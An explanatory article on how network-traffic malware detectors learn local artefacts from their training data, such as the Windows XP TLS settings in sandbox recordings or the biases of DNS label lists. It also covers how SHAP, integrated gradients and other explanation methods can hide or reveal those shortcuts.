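# Training and deployment context in network-traffic malware detectors: learned bias and what explanations reveal

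## Traffic detectors, dataset shift and feature attribution

A traffic detector is a trained model that labels network traffic as malicious or benign. Organisations use these detectors to find infected machines and attacks in progress. Older tools, which are still common, compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns, so they miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Developers instead train a detector on recorded traffic, with each piece labelled malicious or benign, and hope that it learns what malware does in general.

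A traffic recording also contains information about where and when it was made, such as how many routers lay between the attacking machine and the sensor, or which week the researchers ran their attacks. A detector's training context is the network, machines, period, tools and labelling rules behind its training data. Its deployment context is the network and period in which it is later used. A model that has fitted facts about its training context can score almost perfectly there and fail elsewhere. Researchers look for this failure with a cross-network test, which means training on one network's traffic and testing on another's, or with an audit, which means examining which features a detector relies on and whether that reliance is justified.

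### What a detector receives and how researchers test it

The most detailed input is the packet's bytes. Encryption hides most of the content, but the outer headers stay readable. They contain addresses, port numbers and other fields such as the IP TTL, a counter that falls by one at each router, so its value on arrival indicates roughly how far the packet has travelled. Some recent models take packet bytes almost raw. For example, YaTC and NetMamba, two neural networks that *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests, read the first five packets of each connection.

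Most studies work from flow records instead. A flow is all the packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. Its record summarises those packets with measurements such as the connection's duration, the bytes sent in each direction and the gaps between packets, but contains no message content. CIC-IDS2017, a widely used public dataset of staged attacks and simulated office traffic, holds 2.8 million flow records with 78 features each (Campos, 2026, *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*).

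Other detectors use data from the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that turns domain names into addresses. Their inputs are the name a machine looked up, the time of the lookup, the answer, and the DNS TTL, which is how long other servers may cache that answer and is unrelated to the IP TTL. DNS data is useful because some malware finds its controllers through a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which computes a fresh list of domain names for the malware to try. Many of these names look like random letters or don't resolve to an address.

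Whatever the input, training adjusts a model until its output agrees with the labels. The model may be a neural network, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) or a boosted ensemble such as XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the earlier ones. The output is usually a score between 0 and 1, and a flow that scores above a threshold raises an alarm. To test the model, researchers set aside part of the data, commonly a random 20% or 30%, and compare the model's alarms on that part with the labels.

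Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of malicious flows that raise an alarm. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays low if either one is low. With several classes of attack, macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one. The choice of average can greatly change the score. On UNSW-NB15, another public dataset, Campos found that a random forest had a recall of 80.5% when classes were weighted by size but 38.2% when all ten were weighted equally, because it was reliable on little besides benign traffic and one large attack class.

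### Why networks differ, and how to describe the difference

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators had adopted so little of the research on learned intrusion detection when machine learning worked well for product recommendation and spam filtering. Part of their answer was the diversity of traffic. Even within one network, bandwidth, connection length and the mix of applications vary too much over seconds to hours to predict well. Traffic also differs between networks, and they warned against judging a detector on traffic from a small laboratory, which does not resemble a large site's. They also wanted evaluators to find out why a detector gets its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

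*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between the joint distribution P(x, y) in training and in use. For a traffic detector, x is the features of a flow and y is its label. The joint distribution factors as P(y|x)P(x) or P(x|y)P(y), so a shift can come from a change in any of these factors.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a company trains a detector on office traffic and a university installs it in a student residence, where most of the traffic comes from games and video calls. Any given flow would get the same label in both places, but some flows that were rare in the office are common in the residence. *UniAlign* (2026), a paper on classifying traffic under shift, adds two other causes of change in the inputs, a new encryption scheme and a different recording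 device.

In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. The usual network example is the rarity of attacks. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious flows and raises a false alarm on 1% of benign ones. On a test set that is half malicious, its precision is 99%. On a network where one flow in a thousand is malicious, the same rates produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones per 100,000 flows, so precision drops to 9%.

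In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, so identical flow records can have different correct labels. For example, one company's security team scans its own machines for weaknesses every night, and the company labels those flows benign. On another network, the same pattern of flows is the first step of a break-in.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems where the features determine the label, and "label shift" only for problems where the label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Malware detection does not fit neatly into either category. An infection causes traffic, but a security policy may also define an attack by what the traffic looks like. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* suits network data better because it is less strict, treating the causal direction as a reason to expect one kind of shift.

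According to the same chapter, if all the labels could flip while the inputs stayed the same, nobody could detect the change from unlabelled traffic. So no detector is robust to shift in general. Every claim that a detector will transfer assumes that something specific stays fixed, and the natural candidate is the malware's behaviour.

### Local artefacts and the random split

A local artefact is a property of the training context that correlates with the label there but not necessarily elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a local artefact. The standard example in network security is a detector that learns the address range most of the attacks came from. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) includes this example in a list of common errors.

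Artefacts usually enter a dataset when its two classes come from different sources. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or physical activity, without any information about the disease.

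A random train/test split cannot expose a problem like this. If every infected machine in a recording was five routers from the sensor and every clean one was two routers away, distance would separate the classes as well in the test set as in the training set. A model that had learned only distance would then get a perfect test score. Recording more traffic on the same network or repeating the split would not help, because the training and test flows would still come from the same P(x, y), and the test estimates error only under that distribution.

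Random splits have another fault that is easier to repair. A single attack campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, so the test includes near-copies of training examples. Campos measured the effect by training on all campaigns but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each campaign. On CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 for telling attacks from benign traffic fell from 0.997 under a random split to 0.596. Errors in the dataset explain part of that fall. On a corrected version, with repaired flow records and labels, the best F1 with campaigns held out was 0.949. Some held-out campaigns also used attack tools that were missing from the training data, which made the test harder than removing near-copies alone would have.

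Yu and colleagues ran a similar test with machines. On USTC-TFC, a dataset that includes malware traffic, YaTC's macro-F1 was 99.1% when flows were split at random, but 75.2% when all flows initiated by the same machine were kept on the same side of the split. In another experiment, they varied how many source addresses appeared in both the training and test sets. Going from none to all raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points for the two models they tried. When they masked addresses, ports and other identifiers and retrained the models, the gain was only about 8 points. Most of the gain from shared machines therefore came from the models learning these identifiers.

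Splitting the data by campaign or by machine does not remove artefacts that the whole testbed shares. Campos found a likely example in CIC-IDS2018, a successor to the 2017 dataset. With campaigns held out, the detector had surprisingly high recall on cross-site scripting, even though this attack consists of hostile text inside a web request and flow records contain no text. Campos suspects that the way the dataset's makers simulated the attack left a trace in packet timing or flow length, and that the model learned to use it. This is a conjecture, but the high recall is hard to explain without some artefact of this kind.

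Campos trained on each of the two CIC datasets and tested on the other. The datasets share features and attack types but differ in network layout. XGBoost had an F1 of 0.381 going from 2017 to 2018 and 0.274 in the other direction, while the random forest had 0.776 and 0.459. It is fairer to compare these scores with the results inside each dataset when campaigns are kept apart than with 0.997. There the best random forest reached 0.767 on the 2018 data and 0.519 on the 2017 data, so it lost little or nothing by changing network. XGBoost, with 0.580 and 0.596, lost a lot. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes failure across datasets as a recurring property of network intrusion detection, which seems right as a summary of the literature. But a single cross-network score can't show how much of a failure comes from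 the change of network and how much from near-copies that had inflated the original score.

### Five ways to explain a detector

When a cross-network test shows that a detector fails, researchers use explanation methods to find out which feature is responsible. Most of these methods produce a feature attribution, a score for how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. In *SoK*, a survey of explanation methods in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) distinguish local methods, which explain the output for one input, from global methods, which describe the model over a whole dataset.

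SHAP is the method that appears most in what follows. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took it from a problem in game theory: several players earn a payout together, and each should get a fair share. Here the players are the features and the payout is the score. Let N be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the subset S have the values of the flow in question. The Shapley value of feature i is

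φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S. So φᵢ is the average effect of revealing feature i across all orderings. The φ values add up to the difference between this flow's score and the average score.

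To compute v(S), the model needs values for the features outside S. Analysts usually fill these in from a background sample of flows they choose and average the resulting scores, which is the interventional version of SHAP. The conditional version uses only values that tend to occur with the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree in general only if the features are independent, which flow features are not. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice a catch-22. Conditional SHAP needs another model of how the features depend on one another. Interventional SHAP runs the detector on combinations of values that could not occur, such as a flow of two packets and forty megabytes, and uses the resulting scores in its explanation.

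Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that changing the background distribution changes the quantity being estimated, although the background sample is easily mistaken for a technical setting. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that, because a Shapley value explains an output in contrast to the background, the analyst should choose the background to fit the contrast of interest. Sampling noise also affects the results, because an exact calculation for 78 features would run through 2⁷⁷ subsets per feature and general-purpose SHAP software samples instead. Hwang and colleagues show a credit decision for which two runs on the same model gave top-three lists with no feature in common. Their data came from lending, income and health records, but the mechanism is not specific to those fields.

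LIME also explains one output at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the detector f on them, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In the notation of Lundberg and Lee, LIME picks the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The loss L measures how far g is from f, the weights π make copies close to the original count for more, and Ω penalises a complicated g. Like general-purpose SHAP, LIME only requires that the analyst can run the detector on inputs they choose. The analyst has to decide how to alter the copies and what counts as close.

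Integrated gradients requires more access, since it uses the model's derivatives. That suits neural networks and rules out random forests, whose output moves in steps. The analyst picks a baseline input x′, often all zeros, and follows the straight line from x′ to the real input x. The attribution for feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

which is the distance that feature i travels, times the average slope of the score along the way. These attributions also add up, this time to f(x) − f(x′). A feature whose value equals the baseline value gets exactly zero, however steep the slope.

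Permutation importance is a global method that shuffles one feature's values among the flows of a labelled dataset and measures how far accuracy or F1 falls. A large fall means that the trained model relies on the feature, but the information it uses may also be available from other features. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this with a related test in which they set IP addresses to zero instead of shuffling them. When they zeroed the addresses only in the test data, YaTC's macro-F1 on USTC-TFC fell from 99.4% to 88.4%. When they also zeroed the addresses in the training data and retrained, the score rose to 99.5%, which shows that the original model had used the addresses but a new model did just as well without them.

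A surrogate tree describes a detector's behavior as a readable list of if-then rules instead of giving each feature a score. The analyst runs the detector on a set of flows, records its outputs, and trains a small decision tree to reproduce those outputs rather than the true labels. Trustee, an algorithm discussed again later, extracts trees of this kind. How far to believe the rules depends on fidelity, which is how closely the tree's outputs match the detector's. Fidelity is measured on a particular set of flows, so a tree that matches a detector perfectly on one network's traffic may not match it on another's.

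### A detector with two features

A hypothetical detector with two features, each either 0 or 1, shows how dataset shift and feature attribution interact. Feature A is a local artefact, such as whether the packets came from far away, and feature B is real malware behaviour. The detector computes the score f = 0.8A + 0.2B and raises an alarm if f is at least 0.5. Each feature averages 0.5 in the training data.

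A malicious flow with A = B = 1 scores 1.0. With no features known, the expected score is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. With only A known it is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and with only B known it is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Revealing A first therefore adds 0.4, and revealing A after B adds 1.0 − 0.6, again 0.4. So SHAP gives A 0.4, and the same steps give B 0.1. Lundberg and Lee derive a quicker method for linear models, assuming independent features. It multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's value minus its background average, which here gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 for A and 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1 for B.

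That explanation is good because it shows anyone who knows that A is an artefact that the detector relies mainly on it. The conditional version of SHAP would do worse. If A and B agree on every training flow, as they do when the artefact is perfect, knowing either feature determines the other. The expected score then rises from 0.5 to 1.0 whichever feature comes first, so each gets 0.25 and the artefact looks no more important than the malware behaviour.

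When A and B agree on every flow in a recording, a random split of that recording can't reveal how much a detector relies on each. If the detector has the form wA + (1 − w)B, each flow's score is the same whatever w is. Versions with w = 0.8 and w = 0.2 both get 100% precision and recall on any test set drawn from the recording.

The detector then runs on a second network, where A is always 0 because nobody there is far away, and B still averages 0.5. Malware there has A = 0 and B = 1, so it scores 0.2 and the detector misses all of it. The twin with w = 0.2 would have given the same malware 0.8 and caught it.

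If B determines the label on both networks, this is covariate shift. P(y|x) for the full pair of features need not have changed, but P(x) has moved onto a combination that the training data never contained, and recall fell from 100% to zero as a result. *Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) leaves changes in P(x) aside on the ground that they do not affect performance. That holds for a model whose rule is correct everywhere, but a shortcut fails on some inputs. If we condition on A alone, the same shift is a change in P(y|A), because the chance that a flow with A = 0 is malicious rose from 0 to 0.5.

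An analyst on the second network who wants to know why the malware got through could compute SHAP against either background.

| Malicious flow | Background | Average score | SHAP for A | SHAP for B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training network, A = 1, B = 1 | Training network | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Second network, A = 0, B = 1 | Second network | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second network, A = 0, B = 1 | Training network | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

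With the second network's own traffic as background, A gets exactly 0, since its value never differs from its average there, and malware behaviour is the only feature with any credit. An auditor relying on this result would conclude that the detector ignores distance and relies on what malware does, which is backwards. For the same flow and the same model, the training background gives A −0.4, which correctly identifies the missing artefact as the reason for the low score. Both figures are calculated correctly. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes a SHAP value as an average effect and then asks, "average with respect to which distribution?", and here each background supplies a different distribution.

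Other explanation methods also miss the detector's dependence on A on the second network. A is 0 in every flow there, so shuffling its values changes nothing and its permutation importance is zero. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline also assigns A zero attribution. A surrogate tree trained to predict the detector's alarms on that network would be a single leaf, "benign", with perfect fidelity. Setting A to 1 by hand in one of the malicious flows would raise the flow's score from 0.2 to 1.0 and reveal the dependence, but nothing in the second network's traffic would suggest trying this.

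## Malware recorded in a sandbox, benign traffic recorded in a company

A traffic detector needs malicious examples to train on, but live infections are hard to find and label on a working network. Researchers therefore usually run known malware in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and record everything it sends. For benign examples, they record ordinary traffic at a company or university and assume that nearly all of it is harmless. Sandboxes had been in use for about a decade when *A Lustrum of Malware Network Communication* (Lever, Kotzias and colleagues, 2017) studied the traffic of 26.8 million malware samples collected over five years.

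The labels take little work to produce and are mostly correct, but they match where the traffic was recorded. Let y = 1 for a malicious flow and s = 1 for a flow from the sandbox. If every malicious flow comes from the sandbox and every benign one from the company, then y = s throughout the dataset, and P(y|x) = P(s|x) for any features x. Sandbox origin is therefore a perfect local artefact, so held-out accuracy cannot show whether a model has learned the malware's behaviour or something like the sandbox's operating system.

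After deployment, every flow comes from the company, including flows from infected machines. A detector that had learned only to recognise the sandbox would raise no alarms, and its operators could easily mistake this for a clean network and an excellent false-alarm rate.

### An encryption library from Windows XP

Researchers at the network equipment maker Cisco ran into this problem while working on encrypted traffic. In *Deciphering Malware's use of TLS (without Decryption)*, Anderson, Paul and McGrew (2016) studied malware that uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. TLS hides a connection's content, but the connections they recorded began with a readable exchange, in which the program opening the connection lists the ciphersuites (sets of encryption algorithms) it can use, in order of preference, and the extensions (optional features) it supports.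 Programs differ in what they send, and Cisco's *Detecting Encrypted Malware Traffic Without Decryption* uses the exchange as an input because it helps identify the software behind a connection.

However, many programs have no encryption code of their own and call the operating system's library (SChannel on Windows). The lists then identify the operating system instead of the program.

The sandbox that Anderson and colleagues used ran each malware sample for five minutes on Windows XP. Their benign traffic came from a company network with about 500 active users, where most machines ran Windows 7. About 40% of the malicious TLS flows offered exactly the ciphersuite list that SChannel sends by default on XP, compared with about 0.4% of the company's flows. On their dataset of roughly 225,000 flows per class, a rule that flagged flows based solely on this list would have had about 99% precision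 and 41% recall.

The same rule would have been useless to the company. It would have raised about 6,000 alarms over the eight days of recording, mostly for people whose computers were old but not infected. It would also have missed the same malware on a Windows 7 machine, where SChannel sends a different list.

The labelling rule strengthened the shortcut. Anderson and colleagues labelled all TLS traffic from the sandbox malicious, including connections that malware makes to google.com to check whether it is online. They wanted the detector to use the TLS settings of the program making such a connection to tell it apart from an employee's. For a sample that uses SChannel, those settings come from Windows XP and contain nothing specific to malware.

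### Removing the Windows XP flows

Anderson and colleagues corrected for the bias by deleting every flow, malicious or benign, whose list matched XP's default. That left 133,744 malicious flows, which they combined with 135,000 benign ones. They then repeated their ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set for a model trained on the rest. The model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

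| Features | Accuracy, all flows | Accuracy, XP flows removed | Strict recall, all flows | Strict recall, XP flows removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow measurements | 98.9% | 98.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| TLS settings | 98.2% | 96.7% | 63.8% | 59.1% |
| Both | 99.6% | 99.6% | 92.8% | 87.2% |

Strict recall is the share of malicious flows that the model detects when the threshold allows only one false alarm for every 10,000 correct ones. The flow measurements include packet lengths, the gaps between packets and how often each byte value occurs.

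With both sets of features, accuracy did not change, even though two fifths of the malicious flows had carried a near-perfect marker of the sandbox. Strict recall fell by 5.6 points. The researchers removed those flows from the test data as well as the training data, so the fall does not measure what the original detector would lose on a network without XP. A better test would be to run the original detector on traffic from infected machines with other operating systems. The researchers left it to future work to run the samples in several environments.

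Another of their experiments shows more clearly how much the detector relied on XP. They trained on malware from August and September 2015, with the XP flows still included, and tested on 18 malware families recorded over the next eight months. Ten of these families mostly used XP's library. Using only TLS settings as features, the model caught an average of 97% of the flows in those ten families and 83% in the other eight. Two of the ten, Bergat and Yakes, had no examples in the training data, yet the model caught 100% and 98.5% of their flows. The researchers had expected this because the two families shared an operating system with the training examples. A reader who didn't know about the library would mistake it for generalisation to new malware. The researchers warned that the result might not hold if the malware ran on a different operating system.

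Dridex, another malware family missing from the training data, used several TLS programs of its own, and the model with both sets of features caught only 78.5% of its flows. The researchers inspected these flows and found that Dridex often contacted servers with self-signed certificates, which are issued by the server's owner instead of a recognised authority. Adding a feature for self-signed certificates raised the detection rate to 97.9%. Attackers choose their servers' certificates, so the feature should still work in a different sandbox, but the gain was measured on the same family the researchers had inspected to find it. Cross-validated accuracy stayed at 99.6%, so it didn't reflect the improvement, just as it hadn't reflected the earlier removal of a shortcut.

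Anderson and colleagues also argued that the uncorrected data can sometimes be useful, because malware often targets obsolete software and real infections are therefore biased in the same direction as an XP sandbox. That may be true in a hospital with many old machines, but XP's list appeared in only 0.4% of TLS flows on the network they recorded, so few infections there could have involved it.

### Other traces of the sandbox

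All the malicious flows left after the correction came from the sandbox, so the corrected accuracy is open to the same doubt as the original. Flow duration was one of the features, and each sample ran for only five minutes, so no sandbox flow could last longer than that. The malware recordings began in August 2015, while the company traffic dated from May and June 2016 and often resembled that of the newest browsers, such as Firefox 47 and Chrome 51. Most of the malware ran before those versions came out, so a model could partly separate the classes by the age of the software. Near-copies are also a problem. Almost a tenth of the corrected malicious set came from one family, Virlock, whose flows all used the same TLS settings and went to a single server address.

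Anderson and McGrew (2017), in *Machine Learning for Encrypted Malware Traffic Classification*, addressed two related problems with this kind of dataset. Traffic changes over time, and labels can be wrong because sandbox recordings contain harmless connections and company recordings contain undiscovered infections. They used 12 months of data from one sandbox and two company networks. A second company lets researchers check whether false alarms stay rare on a network the model has not seen. It does not let them check whether the model has learned to recognize malware or the sandbox, because all the malicious flows come from that sandbox.

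Running malware on newer operating systems removes the most obvious sandbox artefact. The sandbox in *Limitless HTTP in an HTTPS World* (2018) ran Windows 7 and Windows 10, and about 70% of the malware samples used SChannel, Windows' built-in TLS library. Ordinary office machines run the same systems and send the same TLS settings, so these settings should no longer reveal the sandbox. But they also provide little help in detecting most of those samples, and part of the earlier detector's success may have come from recognising Windows XP's outdated settings.

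Sandboxes also affect what malware does. In *Understanding Malware's Network Behaviors using Fantasm*, 58% of samples showed some network activity within five minutes. Of these, 78% showed more when the sandbox relaxed its restrictions on outside contact than under full containment. A detector may therefore learn how malware really behaves when it fails to reach its controller, but an infected office machine would behave differently.

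There is evidence from outside network traffic that these differences worsen detection. *Demystifying Behavior-Based Malware Detection at Endpoints* (2024) covers detectors that use records of what programs do on a computer. On records from real users' machines, the best detector trained on sandbox records had a detection performance of about 22%, compared with about 52% for one trained on records from real machines. Sandbox training accounts for much of the shortfall, but a large shortfall remained even with training records from real machines.

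### Using data from the deployment network

A Cisco patent, *Leveraging Endpoint and Network Environment Inferences for Malware Traffic Classification* (Anderson, Rehak and colleagues, 2020), proposes adapting the detector to the network where it will be deployed. It lists properties of the environment that can affect traffic, including the operating system, the TLS library, the round-trip time, congestion-control settings and any proxy that rewrites messages. The system compares the sandbox with the deployment network and makes the detector ignore data associated with properties found only in the sandbox. To do this, it can delete the affected training data, much as the 2016 correction did, or train a separate classifier for each type of machine on the network.

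The patent also describes a more general method. It trains a malware classifier and an environment classifier, which separates sandbox traffic from deployment traffic, and uses the environment classifier to improve the malware classifier. This cannot work if all the malicious traffic comes from the sandbox and all the benign traffic comes from deployment, because the two classifiers then have the same task, and ignoring everything that identifies the sandbox would mean ignoring everything that identifies malware. The method needs some benign traffic from the sandbox or some malicious traffic from deployment. The patent notes that malware sometimes generates benign traffic as cover and that a working network usually contains a little malicious traffic. But someone has to find and label those flows, and researchers use sandboxes largely to avoid that work. The patent contains no test results.

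An environment classifier can also measure how much training data differs from deployment data. In *Detecting and Mitigating Sampling Bias in Cybersecurity with Unlabeled Data* (2024), Thirumuruganathan, Deniz and colleagues mix the training set with an equal amount of unlabelled deployment data and train a logistic regression to predict which source each item came from. Accuracy of about 50% on held-out items means the sources are practically indistinguishable, while high accuracy means the detector will probably do worse in deployment than in testing.

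This accuracy is difficult to interpret when the dataset combines sandbox and company traffic. Suppose half the training flows are malicious and come from a sandbox, the other half are benign and come from the company that will use the detector, and the company has almost no infections. The best source classifier would assign sandbox-like flows to the training set and everything else to deployment. It would be right about all the deployment flows and half the training flows, for an accuracy of 75%. The accuracy would be the same whether the sandbox flows stood out because of Windows XP or because malware behaves differently from office software. Even with a perfectly representative sandbox, the classifier would score 75%, because malware is rarer in the company than in the training set.

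Thirumuruganathan and colleagues also use the unlabelled data to repair the detector, by giving some of it provisional labels and retraining. Most of their experiments concern malware files. A classifier trained on the Ember collection had an F1 of 0.725 on another collection, UCSB-Packed, and their best method raised this to 0.938. A classifier trained on UCSB-Packed reached 0.986. However, the provisional labels ultimately come from the biased training set, and the researchers acknowledge that inaccurate labels can make the new classifier worse than the old one. A detector that relied on XP's ciphersuite list would tend to label an infected Windows 7 machine benign, and retraining could then reinforce the mistake.

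Collecting malicious and benign traffic in the same way from the start is safer. In *Malware Detection by Analysing Encrypted Network Traffic with Neural Networks*, Prasse and colleagues (2017) developed a protocol for collecting flows from known malicious and known benign applications. If both kinds of application run on similar computers and networks, the operating system no longer predicts the label.

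The benign class can also come from an unrepresentative source. Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, built a firewall around a model of normal traffic, which treats improbable flows as suspicious. When Luo trained the model on synthetic flows and applied it to real connection records, its false-positive rate was 100%. Retraining on the device's own traffic eliminated false alarms at the level used for blocking. A similar model of activity on a computer had a false-positive rate of 92% when Luo moved it to another machine, and Luo concludes that such models must learn from the device they protect. This kind of failure is obvious, whereas a detector that has learned to recognise a sandbox fails silently. However, training on the device makes any malware already there part of the model's baseline. The firewall detected all 85 attacks in Luo's test, but those attacks were also synthetic.

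### Integrated gradients on company telemetry

*Learning Explainable Representations of Malware Behavior* (Prasse, Brabec and colleagues, 2021) used web traffic records from 348 companies instead of sandbox recordings, with one day in June 2020 for training and one day in July for testing. Existing detectors first converted the records into 216 kinds of named event, such as contact with an unusual server. Security analysts identified the threats, and a neural network learned to predict which threat was present in a sequence of events. Because the malicious examples were infections on company networks, the model could not have succeeded by recognising a sandbox. However, it was trained to tell threats apart, and the study did not address separating malware from benign traffic.

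The researchers used integrated gradients to find the events that most influenced the model's output. For njRAT, a program that gives attackers remote control of a computer, the top events included data theft and contact with suspicious domains, both known behaviours of this malware. They reported similar matches for three other malware families.

They did not test for artefacts, either by removing suspect features or by holding out companies, so a peculiarity of one company's network could have helped the model in both June and July. The match with known behaviour is also weaker evidence than it seems. The analysts had inspected the same network events when they assigned the labels, so events that analysts associate with njRAT were likely to predict the njRAT label.

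The baseline also hid part of the input from the explanation. It set the events to zero but kept the byte counts and time gaps at their actual values, so those inputs automatically got zero attribution. If the model had relied on the timing of one company's traffic, the explanation could not have shown it. This is a real possibility for njRAT, which had only 15 training examples. Each covered five minutes of one user's traffic, so they could all have come from a single infected computer.

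## A botnet detector trained on one month of DNS traffic

Using DNS data can avoid sandbox artefacts, because infected and clean machines on a network use the same DNS servers. But researchers still need labels, which they usually take from lists of known domains, and these lists can introduce other artefacts.

In *Explaining Machine Learning DGA Detectors from DNS Traffic Data*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2022) trained botnet detectors on traffic from January 2021 and used SHAP to identify the features the detectors relied on. They concluded that the training and deployment contexts can each bias a detector's features and the model itself.

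### How a botnet finds its controller

A botnet is a group of infected machines under an attacker's remote control. If the malware contained its controller's address, defenders could extract and block it. A domain generation algorithm (DGA) makes this harder by producing a list of domain names where the malware can look for its controller. The attacker and the malware run the algorithm with the same starting values, often including the date, so both get the same list. Defenders have to block every name on it because the attacker needs to register only one.

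*A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of domain names generated by malware. CoreBot generated 0a85rcbe2wb5n5fkni4i4y.com, while Matsnu, which draws on a word list, generated researchmadness.com.

Once the attacker registers a name, its DNS record gives an IP address and a TTL. A low TTL lets the attacker quickly move the name to another machine when defenders shut down the first.

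### The EXPOSURE detector

*EXPOSURE* (Bilge, Kirda and colleagues, 2011) is a detector for malicious domains of all kinds, including botnet controllers and phishing sites. It computes 15 properties of each domain, in four groups, from DNS answers. A decision tree then uses these properties to label the domain malicious or benign.

| Group | Examples | What the designers expected of malicious domains |
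|---|---|---|
| Timing | Lifespan, daily patterns in the number of lookups | A sudden rise in lookups, then a sudden fall |
| Answers | Number of IP addresses, number of countries | Many addresses in several countries, because attackers use hacked machines wherever they find them |
| DNS TTL | Average, number of changes, share of values in each range | Low values that change often |
| Name | Share of digits, length of the longest dictionary word | More digits and shorter words |

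In cross-validation, the tree caught 98.5% of malicious domains and wrongly flagged 0.9% of benign ones. DNS TTL was already causing false alarms. Bilge and colleagues checked 50 of the domains that EXPOSURE flagged in a larger recording and found three benign ones, all with unusual DNS TTL changes.

They also excluded any domain with fewer than 20 lookups in two and a half months, because timing features based on so few lookups would be unreliable. When they installed EXPOSURE at an internet provider with about 30,000 customers, they trained it on the provider's own traffic for seven days and then retrained it daily, so it was trained and deployed on the same network.

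### The 2021 version

Piras and colleagues recorded traffic at recursive DNS servers, which look up names on behalf of users' machines. They kept only domains that appeared on Alexa's list of popular websites, which they labeled benign, or in DGArchive, which they labeled malicious. DGArchive is a database of generated names, built by reverse-engineering each DGA and computing the names it could produce (Plohmann, 2015, *DGArchive*). Piras and colleagues also removed names that did not resolve. This left 203,034 domains, of which 25,882 were benign and 177,152 malicious.

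These totals were unevenly spread across days. Popular domains reappeared often, while malicious ones were almost always unique. The traffic on 12 January included 6,925 benign domains and 1,324 malicious ones. The traffic on 5 January included very few malicious domains, and models trained on that day did much worse than models trained on 14 January. Piras and colleagues used days from the middle of the month for everything else, so their explanations describe less than a month of traffic.

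The paper's version of EXPOSURE has 24 features: seven for timing, six for answers, nine for DNS TTL and two for the name. The number of distinct IP addresses ranked first by SHAP in two tree ensembles, a random forest and AdaBoost. The two models shared four of their top five features.

The ranking changed in a nearest-neighbour model, which labels a domain according to the most similar training domains, and in a support-vector model, which draws a boundary between the classes. In both, the number of IP addresses counted for little and DNS TTL features counted for more. A likely reason is that a tree splits on one feature at a time and can leave the rest unused, while these two models compare domains on all features at once, so nine related DNS TTL features outweigh a single count of addresses.

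So an auditor could not apply the random forest's feature ranking to a support-vector model trained on the same data. Both rankings may be correct, because the two models may rely on different features, like the hypothetical detectors with w = 0.8 and w = 0.2, which gave identical results on the training network.

### What the labels and the filter added

Having very few IP addresses made the random forest more likely to classify a domain as malicious, and this effect weakened sharply just above a low threshold. Bilge and colleagues had expected the opposite. Part of the discrepancy may reflect real differences between the malicious domains, since EXPOSURE covered many kinds and DGArchive covers only those produced by domain generation algorithms (DGAs). At the internet provider, EXPOSURE found 2,821 generated names that lasted 1.2 days on average and used about three addresses each.

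The list of benign domains is another likely cause. Popular sites often spread their visitors over many servers, and their constant lookups give the sensor more chances to record a new address. If an infected machine looks up a name only once, the sensor records one answer, so the domain will seem to have few addresses, a short life and a DNS TTL that never changes, whatever its purpose. Bilge and colleagues set a minimum number of lookups to deal with this, but Piras and colleagues do not mention one.

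A dentist's website with a few visitors a week would look much the same. Such sites are unlikely to be on either list, so they were mostly missing from training and testing. A detector that treated every unpopular domain as malicious could have scored well in these tests but raised a huge number of false alarms on a real network.

Removing unresolved names also changed the malicious class. *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) describes how attackers generate many names but use only a small subset, and it presents a detector built around the resulting failed lookups. Piras and colleagues discarded such lookups, which are the most distinctive sign of a DGA. The filter makes sense for EXPOSURE, because a name that does not resolve has no IP address or DNS TTL to measure.

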